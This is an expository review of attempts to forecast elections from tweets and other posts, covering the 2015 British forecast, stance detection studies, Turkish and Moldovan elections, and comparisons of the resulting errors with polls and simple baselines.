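| "Clegg is speaking in Leeds tonight!" | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| "I love Farage" | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| "Is anyone else angry with Miliband?" | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| "I love Labour but I'm angry tonight" | 3 | −2 or lower | 0 |

The exclamation mark doubles the second tweet's contribution because the program gives any sentence containing one a positive score of at least 2. The fourth tweet counts for Labour because the program ignores negative words in questions. That rule makes sense for a friendly "are you angry?", but people often express political hostility as a question. The last tweet, from a Labour supporter in a bad mood, is not counted.

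Thelwall and colleagues developed SentiStrength on comments that friends left for each other on MySpace, an early social network. It gave the same positive score as human readers for 60.6% of 1,041 test comments, against 47.3% for always guessing the most common score. For negative emotion it matched the readers 72.8% of the time, against 69.9% for assuming that no comment contained any. Its negative scores also followed the readers' more closely than those of any rival program. Thelwall and colleagues still concluded that SentiStrength "is not good at identifying negative emotion". The British forecast depended on it to remove the hostile tweets. The program's home page claims human-level accuracy for short English texts "except political texts".

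### Adding up enthusiasm

Summing the scores gives enthusiastic tweets more weight. Suppose party A appears in 800 neutral tweets with a positive score of 1, and party B in 200 tweets with a score of 4. Each party's scores add up to 800, so each gets half the vote. Counting non-negative tweets would give A 80%, while counting only positive ones would give B 100%.

It is hard to see why this should improve an estimate of votes, since enthusiastic and lukewarm supporters each have one vote. If supporters of a newer party write more excitedly than supporters of an established one, the newer party gains from both the number of their tweets and their style.

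For each party, the researchers added a share for tweets naming the party to a share for tweets naming its leader. The Conservatives' total was 0.512, of which 0.404 (79%) came from tweets naming Cameron and 0.108 from tweets naming the party. These totals are not vote shares; the forecast gave the Conservatives about 30% of the vote.

A prime minister's name appears in tweets about summits, floods and official visits, many of them neutral. During the campaign, Cameron received more mentions than Miliband, the Liberal Democrat Nick Clegg or Nigel Farage of UKIP, and most of them were negative, according to the political scientist Mark Shephard. The Conservative estimate therefore depended heavily on how well the program could distinguish attacks on Cameron from other tweets about him.

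### Tweets about other Greens

Searching for names also returned tweets unrelated to the election. The researchers checked their search terms and found that only 19.4% of the tweets containing "Greens" were about the British party. The word can also refer to parties abroad, vegetables or parts of a golf course.

Sentiment analysis would not correct for tweets that use a party's name to mean something else. "I love my greens" is positive, so a researcher who searches for "greens" would count a tweet about vegetables as support for the Green Party. These mistakes affect some parties more than others. "UKIP" rarely means anything else, whereas "Labour" is also an ordinary word and "Conservatives" can refer to the Canadian party.

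However, the forecast underestimated the Greens, giving them about 2% of the vote when they won 3.8%. The Greens' published total differs from the sum of its two parts, perhaps because the researchers scaled it down to allow for the false matches.

### The forecast vote shares

The table compares the forecast with the result in Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland and its separate parties. The official figures come from *General Election 2015*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Hawkins, Keen and Nakatudde (2015). The forecast shares and the average of the final polls come from Fisher and Lewis-Beck's *Forecasting the 2015 British General Election*, which reviewed all twelve academic forecasts. The forecast and poll figures are in whole percentages, except for the UKIP forecast, which is more exact.

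| Party | Twitter forecast (%) | Result (%) | Error (points) | Final polls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 30 | 37.7 | −7.7 | 34 |
| Labour | 29 | 31.2 | −2.2 | 34 |
| UKIP (opposed to EU membership) | 23.8 | 12.9 | +10.9 | 13 |
| Liberal Democrats | 5 | 8.1 | −3.1 | 9 |
| SNP (Scottish National Party) | 9 | 4.9 | +4.1 | 5 |
| Greens | 2 | 3.8 | −1.8 | 5 |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalists) | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
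| MAE (points) | | | 4.3 | 1.3 |

The forecast's MAE of about 4.3 points was more than three times that of the polls. Using the 2010 result as the forecast would have given an MAE of 4.8 points in an election with unusually large changes, so the tweets did only slightly better.

UKIP and the Conservatives account for three fifths of the total error. The forecast overestimated UKIP and underestimated the Conservatives, so their combined forecast share was only 3.2 points too high. Some people who praised UKIP on Twitter may have voted Conservative. But the figures could look the same if UKIP's supporters just tweeted more often or more excitedly than Conservative voters.

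Fisher and Lewis-Beck noticed that only the Twitter forecast exaggerated the three big changes since 2010: the rise of UKIP and the SNP and the collapse of the Liberal Democrats. It predicted that UKIP would gain about 20.6 points and the SNP about seven across Great Britain, but they gained 9.7 and 3.2. Most other teams underestimated the changes because they expected the parties to drift back towards their earlier results.

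Jokes and attacks may have added to the totals of the parties that people argued about most. Good Authority, a political science site, counted more than 430,000 uses of #UKIP and 335,000 of #SNP, and noted that opponents often used #WhyImVotingUKIP to mock the party. SentiStrength would probably give an ironic tweet such as "I'm voting UKIP because I love queues" a positive score of 3. Good Authority also counted roughly one #snpout for every four uses of #VoteSNP, and "SNP out" contains no obviously negative word.

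### From shares to seats

Each British constituency elects the candidate with the most votes, so a party's seats depend on where its voters live. To forecast seats, the Cardiff and Manchester group combined the shares from Twitter with the parties' previous support and applied the swing since 2010.

In the simplest version of this method, uniform swing, a forecaster adds each party's national change in vote share to its last result in every constituency. The Twitter forecast had the Conservatives losing about seven points and Labour losing about one. Suppose the Conservatives beat Labour by 41% to 37% in a constituency in 2010. The new estimate would be 34% to 36%, and the seat would go to Labour. This is how Labour could win more seats than the Conservatives with slightly fewer votes.

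The next table sets the seat forecast beside a uniform-swing projection that Fisher and Lewis-Beck made from the final polls.

| Party | Twitter forecast | Projection from final polls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 285 | 270 | 330 |
| Labour | 306 | 285 | 232 |
| SNP | 9 | 55 | 56 |
| Liberal Democrats | 21 | 19 | 8 |
| UKIP | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Plaid Cymru | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Greens | 1 | 1 | 1 |

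(The announcement in March gave the Conservatives 286 seats. The result leaves out the Speaker, who presides over the Commons and won one further seat.)

The Twitter forecast gave the Conservatives 45 seats too few and the SNP 47 too few. In total, it gave about 92 of Great Britain's 632 seats to the wrong party, compared with about 64 for the projection from polls.

The SNP's missing seats cannot come from a shortage of support in the tweets. The party stands only in Scotland, which cast about 9.7% of Great Britain's votes. Its share there follows from its British share:

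SNP share in Scotland = SNP share in Great Britain / Scotland's share of British votes

The actual result works out to about 50% of the Scottish vote for the SNP (4.9 / 9.7). UK Parliament's *General Election 2015* reports that this share won the party 95% of Scotland's seats. The forecast works out to about 93% of the Scottish vote (9 / 9.7). No party has that much support, and one that did would win all 59 Scottish seats, but the forecast gave the SNP only nine.

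Uniform swing would explain the contradiction. If the group added the SNP's national gain of about seven points to the party's result in each Scottish constituency, the SNP would rise from 20% to about 27% in Scotland, far behind Labour, which had won 42% there in 2010. The rest of the gain would go to English and Welsh constituencies where the SNP had no candidates. The researchers warned that their method worked poorly for parties with geographically concentrated support.

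The polls led to a much better figure because Fisher and Lewis-Beck used separate polls for Scotland. Doing the same with tweets would require knowing which users live in Scotland. It might also have lowered the SNP's estimated vote share, since people in England could tweet about the party but not vote for it.

The mistake over the SNP also inflated Labour's total. The SNP gained 50 seats, 40 from Labour and ten from the Liberal Democrats, but the forecast predicted a gain of three. The conversion therefore probably accounts for at least 37 of Labour's 74 surplus seats and at least seven of the Liberal Democrats' 13.

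By contrast, most of the Conservative seats missing from the forecast were due to errors in its vote shares. The number of seats depends above all on the Conservative lead over Labour, which was 6.5 points in the election but only one point in the forecast. The Twitter forecast underestimated both parties, so its errors partly cancelled out in the lead, whereas the polls showed a tie. Its Conservative seat total was therefore closer than the polls', although its estimate of the party's vote was worse. Even with the right vote shares, uniform swing would have left the Conservatives about ten seats short, because they did unusually well in closely fought constituencies.

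Converting vote shares into seats accounts for roughly 57 of the 92 misplaced seats, and the tweets for roughly 35. The largest error in vote share barely affected the seat totals. The forecast for UKIP was off by nearly 11 percentage points but only four seats, because a party with 24% support spread evenly across the country would win almost no constituencies. Anyone who looked only at seats would think that the forecast had done well on UKIP and that the tweets had caused its large error on the SNP.

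### The polls missed too

The polls' failure to predict a Conservative majority led to an official inquiry. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, blamed the error mainly on unrepresentative samples, with too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives. They found little evidence that people had lied about their intentions, and thought late changes of mind could explain at most about one point of the error in the Conservative lead.

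Pollsters had thus sampled the wrong people, even though they could ask them directly how they would vote and weight the answers by age and region. The Twitter forecast also relied on an unrepresentative sample, and it inferred votes from tweets. The polls and the forecast also made different kinds of error. The final polls were wrong about the gap between the two large parties but, on average, came within a point and a half of the result for each of the Liberal Democrats, UKIP and the Greens.

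The Twitter forecast used data that ended more than a month before the election, so comparing it with the final polls is slightly unfair. But later data might not have helped much. The polls had shown the two large parties level for months, and Fisher and Lewis-Beck found that forecasts made close to the election were not systematically better than earlier ones. Another project, involving the University of Warwick, combined tweets with polls and updated its estimates daily. On the afternoon of election day, it put Labour on about 34% and the Conservatives on 33%, according to DataIQ. Both parties' actual vote shares fell outside the project's published ranges.

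### The journal version

The Cardiff and Manchester group published a four-page version in the journal *Electoral Studies* in 2016. The abstract of *140 Characters to Victory?* still reports "a hung parliament with Labour holding the majority of seats", meaning that Labour would be the largest party, since its predicted 306 seats were 20 short of a majority. It presents the method as a "baseline" model and a response to the lack of genuine forecasts from Twitter. The claim that nobody had yet issued a forecast before a vote is probably too strong, because the Groningen group had displayed a running estimate during the Dutch campaign of 2011. But the British researchers had put a complete set of vote shares and seats on record, and left the prediction unchanged after it failed.

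## Labelling whom a tweet supports instead of how it sounds

The 2015 British forecast depended on a program that measures emotion, but estimating votes requires knowing which party the author supports. Since about 2016, many researchers have trained programs to judge this directly, a task called stance detection. The researcher names a target in advance, such as a candidate, and the program classifies each text by whether its author favours the target, opposes it or gives no clue.

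A tweet's tone can be the opposite of its stance toward a candidate. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup". The tweet praises Bush, but whoever wrote it probably opposes Donald Trump, who was competing with Bush for the Republican nomination. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race", in which the negative word "sad" expresses support for Hillary Clinton. Even the word "love" can express support or opposition. *Sentiment is Not Stance* (Bestvater and Monroe) points out that someone might love the protesters at a march, or might love to see them arrested.

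### How far perfect sentiment labels would go

Mohammad and colleagues published the first collection of tweets that people had labelled for both tone and stance. Nineteen teams used the stance labels in a competition, SemEval-2016 Task 6. The collection has 4,163 tweets on five targets: Clinton, atheism, the feminist movement, legal abortion, and the statement that climate change is a real concern. The group found the tweets through hashtags such as #Hillary4President and #HillNo, then deleted those hashtags so that a program could not just look for them. About eight people judged the stance of each tweet, and the group kept those on which at least 60% agreed. A few months later, other annotators judged the tone without knowing the target.

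Of the roughly 980 tweets about Clinton, about 297 were positive in tone, but only about 163 supported her. At least 134 of the positive tweets (45%) expressed no support for her, yet the positive-tweet rule would count them as votes. The researchers had deliberately chosen a mix of friendly, hostile and neutral hashtags, so these proportions may not hold for all tweets about Clinton.

The researchers then tested how well stance could be recovered from tone if nobody made any mistakes in judging the tone. They took the human sentiment labels and assigned positive tweets to one side and negative tweets to the other, choosing for each target whichever direction worked better. They measured success with the F1 score:

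F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is again how often a label is right, and recall is the share of tweets that should get a label and do. The table shows the average F1 for "favour" and "against", where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Clinton | Average of five targets |
|---|---|---|
| Most common stance for every tweet | 36.8 | 40.1 |
| Human sentiment labels | 62.2 | 53.1 |
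| Human sentiment labels, plus whom the opinion is about | 72.5 | 56.1 |
| Winner of the competition | 57.7 | 56.0 |
| Mohammad and colleagues' own stance program | 60.2 | 58.3 |

Tone was useful for predicting stance towards a candidate. For Clinton, predictions based on perfect sentiment labels were slightly better than those of programs trained on stance, and also using the target of each opinion improved the score by another ten points. But the predictions still contained many mistakes, and no real sentiment program has perfect labels.

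The hardest tweets to classify were the roughly one third that expressed an opinion on something other than the target, as in the tweet about Bush. The group's stance program scored 62.5 on tweets about the target itself and only 37.9 on the others. This is a serious weakness in elections with several parties, where people often reveal whom they oppose by praising a rival.

Searching for names can also miss clear statements of support. One person in the collection planned to vote for "Monica Lewinsky's Ex-boyfriends Wife". About 28% of the Clinton tweets contained neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton", although deleting the hashtags must have raised that figure.

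### What happens to an estimate when tone replaces stance

Bestvater and Monroe compared tone and stance in three sets of American political texts. They hand-labelled tweets about the 2017 Women's March and about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 nomination to the Supreme Court. The third set was answers mentioning Trump from a survey that asked people what made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried about politics. They took the tone of each answer from the question, so an answer about pride counted as positive, and the stance from whether the same person said elsewhere in the survey that they approved of Trump.

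The percentages below follow from their published counts. "Supportive" means in favour of the march, of Trump or of Kavanaugh's confirmation.

| Texts | Number | Tone and stance differ (%) | Supportive (%) | Positive in tone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's March tweets | 19,612 | 21.5 | 86.5 | 70.0 |
| Survey answers about Trump | 7,146 | 24.0 | 39.7 | 42.7 |
| Kavanaugh tweets | 3,660 | 50.8 | 54.3 | 24.9 |

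A researcher who treated every positive text as support would misjudge nearly a quarter of the answers about Trump but misestimate his overall support by only three percentage points. The errors nearly cancelled out because 967 answers from his critics were positive and 747 from his supporters were negative.

Counting positive tweets as support would also turn Kavanaugh's narrow majority into support of 25%. His supporters were angry about the delays and the accusations against him, and 1,467 of their tweets were negative, while only 391 tweets from his opponents were positive. O'Connor and colleagues had hoped in 2010 that such errors would cancel out, but that depends on how each side is talking about the subject, and a researcher with only sentiment scores cannot tell whether they do.

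Better sentiment analysis did not help measure stance. Bestvater and Monroe trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise tone, and it reached an F1 score of 0.954 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the Kavanaugh tweets. When they used its output to measure stance, it did little better than guessing. The same model reached 0.938 on stance when it was trained on stance labels.

They also showed how substituting tone for stance can distort a study's conclusions. Conservatives should be more likely than liberals to approve of Trump. In people's own survey answers, each step towards the conservative end of a five-point scale multiplied the odds of approving of him by about nine. The factor was 2.7 when the BERT model trained on stance inferred approval, and 1.5 when the one trained on tone did. In the Kavanaugh tweets, the link between ideology and support disappeared when the researchers relied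 on tone, so liberals and conservatives would have appeared to dislike Kavanaugh equally.

### Three Democratic primaries

Two researchers applied this distinction to estimating vote shares in the 2016 Democratic presidential primaries in New Hampshire, South Carolina and Massachusetts. They criticized earlier work for treating the tone of the language as political support, counting tweets instead of people, and discarding negative tweets. They built a classifier that graded the strength of political support or opposition, and compared 12 ways of estimating vote shares.

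These states were a harder test than the 2010 Senate races, where guessing 50% everywhere worked well. Bernie Sanders won New Hampshire easily, Clinton won South Carolina by a wide margin, and Massachusetts was close. A method that gave similar estimates everywhere, as the lexicon did in 2008, would have failed in at least one state.

Counting users instead of tweets improved the estimates, as did weighting users by where they appeared to live and which party they seemed to favour. Including negative tweets did not consistently help. This is surprising because negative tweets about one candidate should be most informative about support for the other when there are two main candidates. One possible reason is that many of Clinton's critics were Republicans who were not going to vote for Sanders in a Democratic primary.

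### From posts to people

Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that stance belongs to a person and that researchers should infer it for users. They think most researchers label single messages because detailed information about users is hard to get. They distinguish an attitude, a private evaluation, from a stance, which people generally express in public. They suggest using language models to infer a user's values, beliefs and personality from their posts, and then using this profile to judge where the user stands on a target.

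Labelling users suits election estimates, but the suggestion about personality is riskier because it adds another uncertain inference before the researcher estimates the vote. A better profile also wouldn't fully remove the gap between what people say in public and what they think.

### Turkey 2018: sorting users by what they retweet

On 24 June 2018, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won re-election as president of Turkey against five other candidates, with 52.6% of the vote. Kutlu, Darwish and Elsayed (2018), in *Devam vs. Tamam*, collected 108 million tweets from the two months before the election and sorted users into his supporters and opponents. They did so without measuring tone at all:

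1. They searched for users who had put a party in their name, or a political hashtag in their profile. Erdoğan's supporters used #devam ("continue") and his opponents #tamam ("enough"). After checking the accounts by hand, the researchers had 3,866 labelled users.
2. They gave the same label to anyone who had retweeted at least ten tweets that one camp had written or shared, and none from the other.
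3. They repeated this with the enlarged camps, 11 times in all, until no new users qualified.

This method labelled 652,729 users, 279,181 of them (42.8%) as Erdoğan supporters. Kutlu and colleagues wanted to describe the two camps and did not compare this share with the vote. As an estimate of his vote, it would have been 9.8 points too low and would have wrongly put him below the majority he needed to win in the first round.

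Counting these users' tweets would have come closer than counting each person once, with 46.9% for Erdoğan. His supporters had written about 100 tweets each and his opponents about 85, which partly made up for the shortage of supporters.

Mislabelled users probably explain little of the gap. *Embeddings-Based Clustering for Target Specific Stances* (2020), which also used 108 million tweets about this election, grouped users by the similarity of what they wrote. It achieved a precision of 90% in identifying their stance and a recall of more than 80%. Suppose that Kutlu and colleagues had labelled 90% of each camp correctly and that their users had voted exactly like the country. The formula used for the 2008 data would then give:

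measured share = 0.9 × 52.6% + 0.1 × 47.4% = 52.1%

Mistakes on that scale would have lowered Erdoğan's estimated share by only half a point if they affected both camps equally. The rest must come from who was on Twitter and who received a label. The method leaves out people who retweeted too little or retweeted both sides, and Erdoğan's voters may have been more common among them.

*Predicting Election Results Via Social Media* (2022) estimated vote shares for the same election and compared them with the result. Its authors also inferred each user's stance from retweets, then tried four ways of counting:

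- Count all labelled users equally.
- Weight each city by its number of voters.
- For cities with few labelled users, borrow information from socially similar cities.
- Compare the estimate for each city with earlier election results, and use the difference to detect and allow for bias.

Weighting by city can change the estimate of a candidate's support. Suppose two cities have a million voters each. In one, 40% of 8,000 labelled users support Erdoğan, and in the other, 65% of 2,000 do. Counting all users equally gives him 4,500 of 10,000, or 45%. Weighting the cities equally gives him 52.5%.

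Every method except the simple count of users did better than estimates based on counting tweets. The two that used similar cities and earlier results also beat almost all the traditional polls. This is one of the better results in the field, but the study appeared four years after the election, and earlier results help a lot. A forecast that repeated Erdoğan's 51.8% from 2014 would have been less than a point off. As with the Dutch poll weights, only the accuracy gained beyond the older information should be attributed to the tweets.

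Both Turkish studies also benefited because people could treat the election as a choice for or against one man. Dividing users into two camps does not show how the opposition's votes would split among the other candidates.

### Moldova 2024: a language model as labeller

*Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva, 2026) used Gemini, Google's language model, for the labelling. In that election, President Maia Sandu, who wanted Moldova to join the European Union, faced Alexandr Stoianoglo, whose backers included a party with traditional links to Russia. Moldovans also voted in a referendum on EU membership on the day of the first round, 20 October 2024.

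The researchers showed Gemini a few labelled examples and asked it to write a short reason before choosing each label. It labelled each post as supporting, opposing or neutral towards Europe or Sandu, and did the same for Russia or Stoianoglo. A post could be both pro-Europe and anti-Russia, so the researchers could keep posts that mentioned both sides, which the British group had dropped in 2015.

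Gemini matched the labels of two human experts on more than 90% of 200 test tweets, with a margin of error of about four points. The researchers used the same tweets to choose the best of several sets of instructions, so accuracy on new tweets may be slightly lower.

Of the 45,695 posts collected from X, 43% were neutral, 20% anti-Russia, 13% pro-Europe, and 13% both pro-Europe and anti-Russia. All other combinations made up the remaining 11%, so pro-Europe posts outnumbered anti-Europe posts by more than two to one. Piras and colleagues do not compare these shares with the vote. Sandu won the election, but the referendum passed with only just over 50%, so the posts would have been very misleading about its outcome.

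The languages of the posts suggest why. On X, about three quarters of the posts were in English, 7% were in Romanian and 3% in Russian. Many of the people posting on X were probably foreigners interested in Russia and Ukraine who could not vote in Moldova, so even perfect labels of their stance would not show how Moldovans would vote. On Facebook, 80% of the 3,446 posts were in Romanian, but the posts came from only 393 users. Inferring each user's stance would also have been difficult on X, where the average account contributed only 1.5 posts.

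Language models were less accurate in the tests on posts from Bluesky and a political forum, but those tests used different texts and labels. According to *Stay Tuned*, earlier work found that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples, can improve its judgement of stance. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 data sets and still listed implied stances and cultural bias in the training data among the unsolved problems.

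In nearly all these tests, a label counts as correct if it matches the one given by another person who read the same text, and that person may be wrong about whom the author supports.

### Asking the authors themselves

*(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared people's tweets with their survey answers to find out how often readers misjudge tweets. The answers came from the COVID States Project, an online survey that questioned about 20,000 Americans in each round during 2020 and early 2021. About 14% of respondents gave a Twitter username.

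The study covered Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines. For Trump, the researchers used the survey's question about voting. People who said they had voted for Joe Biden or intended to counted as against Trump, Trump voters as for him, and people who were unsure as neutral. This part of the study therefore tests how well careful human readers, rather than a program, can infer a person's vote from a tweet.

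The researchers chose one tweet per person on each subject, aiming for equal numbers of people who were for, against and neutral. They analysed 1,372 tweets by 1,129 people. Two members of the team read each tweet and judged its author's stance without knowing the survey answers, and a third settled disagreements. The two readers also recorded how confident they were. When comparing the tweets with the survey, the researchers left out any on which either reader had no confidence.

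The table shows how often the survey answer agreed with the readers' judgement, leaving out people who gave neutral answers.

| Subject | Readers judged the author in favour: survey agreed | Readers judged the author against: survey agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | over 90% | about 75% |
| Masks | about 70% | over 90% |
| Vaccines | about 70% | over 90% |

When the readers thought that someone supported Trump, they were nearly always right. But about a quarter of the people they judged to be against him had said in the survey that they had voted for him or would do so. The readers' mistakes on masks and vaccines also tended towards the more liberal position.

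A rough calculation shows how much this could affect an estimate. Suppose a sample contains 100 Biden voters and 100 Trump voters, and readers correctly identify 95 of the Biden voters, since Joseph and colleagues say that they "almost always" did. If a quarter of all the people judged to be against Trump are Trump voters, the readers must have misjudged about 32 Trump voters. They would then judge 127 of the 200 people, or about 63%, to be against Trump, although the sample is evenly divided.

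Changes of opinion explain only part of the disagreement between people's tweets and their survey answers. Many surveys on vaccines took place before any vaccine was available, while many of the tweets were about getting the injection. But when people answered the survey twice, their two answers agreed much more often than their tweets and survey answers did, even over similar lengths of time. Joseph and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to express some views on Twitter, whose users lean left. Some respondents may also have given somebody else's username, which would make the readers seem less accurate than they were.

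The readers almost never recognised from their tweets the people who had given neutral answers. For Trump, these were the undecided voters, about 8% of respondents. Joseph and colleagues think people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds, so someone undecided in the survey may have chosen a side by the time they posted.

Many tweets gave little evidence of the writer's position. For nearly half of the tweets about Trump, neither reader was very confident in their label. Tweets about lockdowns were even harder to label. For example, parents complained that homeschooling was exhausting, but many of them supported the lockdown that had closed the schools. On lockdown tweets where neither reader was very confident, their agreement fell to an alpha of 0.40, even lower than that of the Irish annotators.

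The study tested single tweets. Readers might have done better if they had seen everything a person had written, just as all of a person's likes were a better guide than the latest one in the Danish Facebook study. Another possible improvement is to train a model on people's own statements instead of readers' guesses. Bestvater and Monroe did this with survey answers about approving of Trump, and their stance-trained model reached an F1 of 0.854 on new answers. But those people were writing privately, in reply to a question about politics. Of the 15,160 people who gave Joseph and colleagues a valid username, only 3,323 (22%) had posted anything that matched the search terms for Trump.

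## The estimates compared with results, polls and simple baselines

A four-point error is respectable when an election overturns the party system, but poor when hardly anyone changes sides. In his meta-analysis, Gayo-Avello therefore compared the early Twitter estimates with the prediction that every party would repeat its last result. He knew of no accepted baseline for vote shares and admitted that this one works badly when there are new parties or changing coalitions. But he thought that any method with a larger error than this baseline should count as a failure.

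The table adds later elections to his comparison. All figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Election | Mention count | Estimate from tone or stated support | Last result repeated | Polls | Fixed before the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president 2008, seven states | 15.9 | 13.1 (lexicon, one vote per user) | 5.9 | – | No |
| Germany 2009 | 1.7 | – | 3.8 | 1.1 to 1.7 | No |
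| US Senate 2010, six races | 17.1 | 7.6 (praise plus attacks on the opponent) | 8.9 | – | No |
| Ireland 2011 | 5.6 | 5.8 (positive tweets) | 6.3, probably too low | 1.6 | No |
| Singapore 2011 | 5.2 | – | 3.4 | Banned | No |
| Netherlands 2011 | 2.2 (one day) | 2.0 (non-negative tweets, fitted to polls) | 2.4, probably too low | 1.6 | Unclear |
| France 2012, presidential run-off | – | 3.3 (proportions from hand-coded examples) | – | 0.4 to 1.9 | Not reported |
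| France 2012, legislative | – | 2.4 (same method) | – | 1.2 | Not reported |
| Italy 2013 | – | 1.6 (stated intentions) | – | – | Issued on the last day of voting |
| United Kingdom 2015 | – | 4.3 (non-negative tweets, weighted by enthusiasm) | 4.8 | 1.3 | Yes |

The Irish and Dutch estimates differ from those in Gayo-Avello's meta-analysis. He uses Bermingham and Smeaton's error against the polls for Ireland, and the error from Tjong Kim Sang and Bos's test with equal tweet counts for the Netherlands. He also gives an error of 1.33 points for "normalized counts" in the Dutch election, which would be 12 seats, but the Dutch paper reports no such error.

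Two of his baselines also look too low. Fianna Fáil's share of the vote for the five Irish parties in the comparison fell from at least 42% to about 21%. The other four together must have gained what it lost, so the average change was at least eight points, and his baseline of 6.3 cannot be right for those five parties. In the Netherlands, the PVV and 50Plus had no senators before 2011 and then won 11 seats. Repeating the previous result would have given those seats to other parties, a total error of at least 22 seats, or an average of at least 2.4 points per party.

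With these corrections, the estimates from tweets look a little better than Gayo-Avello's verdict suggests. Mention counts were more accurate than assuming a repeat of the previous election's result in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, but less accurate in Singapore and in both American elections. Estimates that used tone were more accurate than that baseline in four of the five elections where both figures exist, although the Dutch estimate also relied on polls.

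However, those were mostly elections in which many voters switched parties. Fianna Fáil collapsed, Wilders's party entered the Dutch Senate, and UKIP and the SNP surged. Almost any recent information would predict such elections better than the previous result. In Turkey in 2018, by contrast, a forecast that repeated Erdoğan's previous share would have been less than a percentage point off.

Polls are a much harder standard to meet. In the table, only the German mention count had an error within the range of the polls, and that estimate depended on leaving out the Pirate Party. Wherever the polls' error is known, every other estimate was less accurate than the polls, and in Ireland and Britain the estimates' errors were more than three times as large.

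Wider reviews, such as Ceron and colleagues' comparison of 219 estimates, reach similar conclusions. Phillips and colleagues screened 958 abstracts on all kinds of prediction from social media and kept 106 studies. In one of the election studies, a count of mentions in India was off by 4.5 points. A Taiwanese study nearly halved its error by giving popular posts more weight, but was still off by four points. In the 2012 Republican primaries, Facebook and blogs tracked the polls better than Twitter did, and taking retweets into account made the Twitter estimates worse. Phillips and colleagues concluded that the volume of posts, with or without sentiment, is probably a poor way to predict election results.

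### Picking the winner

Some researchers report only how many winners they predicted correctly. Getting 80% right is better than chance, but Metaxas and colleagues pointed out that American incumbents have historically won re-election about nine times out of ten, so always picking the incumbent would do better without using any tweets. Gayo-Avello wrote that researchers whose method was not clearly better than this had built "a convoluted Rube Goldberg version of the baseline", and he advised them to try the baseline on past elections before doing anything else.

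The incumbency baseline makes no prediction for an open seat, and it fails when voters throw out a government, the kind of election people most want to forecast. A better test is to combine incumbency with whatever else is known in advance and measure how much social media data improves the forecast.

Two studies added social media data to models based on party, incumbency and other information, and both found small gains. For the 2011 election in New Zealand, Phillips and colleagues report that predictions based on candidates' numbers of Facebook friends were right only 16.7% of the time. A model using incumbency, party and similar facts was right 88.1% of the time, and adding Facebook data raised this to 90.5%. For the American elections of 2010, a model using party, incumbency and other outside information was right about 81.5% of the time. Adding the candidates' own tweets raised this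 to 83.8%, according to Gayo-Avello's meta-analysis, and adding data on the network of accounts around them raised it to about 88%.

### More tweets, more votes

In *More Tweets, More Votes*, a much larger study, DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues (2013) tested whether candidates who were mentioned more on Twitter also got more votes. They took a random tenth of all tweets from the three months before the 2010 and 2012 elections to the US House of Representatives, and found 542,969 that named a Democratic or Republican candidate. In 795 contested races, they compared the Republican's share of the two candidates' mentions with the Republican's share of their combined vote. They ignored tone, so "I love Nancy Pelosi" and "Nancy Pelosi should be impeached" counted equally.

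In the 406 races of 2010, the line that best fitted the data was:

Republican vote share = 37.0 + 0.268 × Republican share of mentions

Vote share rose with share of mentions, but more slowly. A Republican with no mentions could expect 37% of the vote, one with half the mentions about half, and one with 80% of the mentions about 58%. Using the share of mentions as the estimate would have put the last candidate at 80%, because it assumes that ten extra points of mentions mean ten extra points of the vote. In these races, they went with fewer than three. Mentions alone explained 26% of the variation in vote share.

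DiGrazia and colleagues then added information that a forecaster would already have, including whether the Republican was the incumbent, the district's demographics, how John McCain did there in 2008, and how often CNN mentioned each candidate. The new model explained 92% of the variation, and the weight on mentions dropped from 0.268 to 0.022. Ten extra points of mentions now went with 0.2 points of the vote, while being the incumbent went with 11. The remaining link was statistically significant, which is the paper's main claim, but its standard error suggests that mentions added well under 1% to the variation explained. The researchers could not repeat this step for 2012 because they had no matching population data for that year's redrawn districts.

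Fabio Rojas, one of the four researchers, made a much bolder claim in the *Washington Post* before the journal article appeared. He wrote that their Twitter data had predicted the winner in 404 of the 406 races. Nagler (2013), in *No, You Can't Predict US Congressional Election Outcomes with Tweet Shares*, replied that the paper's own graph showed many candidates with most of the mentions had lost. He guessed that the figure came from the model that combined tweets with all the other information, and doubted that even this model had predicted 404 races correctly. He thought incumbency or the district's last presidential vote would probably predict results far better than tweets.

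Gelman (2013), in *The Tweets-Votes Curve*, suggested reversing the analysis and using a candidate's popularity to explain their Twitter mentions. Unknown and fringe candidates get little attention, and strong ones get more. He also thought that tweets might be more useful when forecasters have little other information or many candidates are standing.

### Attention without support

If Gelman is right, mentions can follow votes even though no tweet is a vote. Let v(p) be party p's share of the vote and r(p) the number of tweets about it, by friends and enemies alike, for each vote it wins. Then:

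share of mentions for p = v(p) × r(p) / Σ (v × r)

If r is the same for every party, the shares of mentions equal the shares of votes, even if every tweet is negative. There is some reason to expect r to be roughly similar across parties. Bermingham and Smeaton observed that a large party has more members and candidates and attracts more attention during a campaign. It also has more opponents with a reason to complain about it.

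But r can differ greatly. In the German data of 2009, the Pirates received roughly 25 times as many mentions per vote as the Christian Democrats. In the run-off of the Italian primary of 2012, Renzi had more than four times as many per vote as Bersani, if the November counts are a fair guide. A researcher can calculate r only after the election, too late for a forecast. A value from an earlier election would help only if r stayed the same, and a scandal, a new leader or a popular joke can change it within a day.

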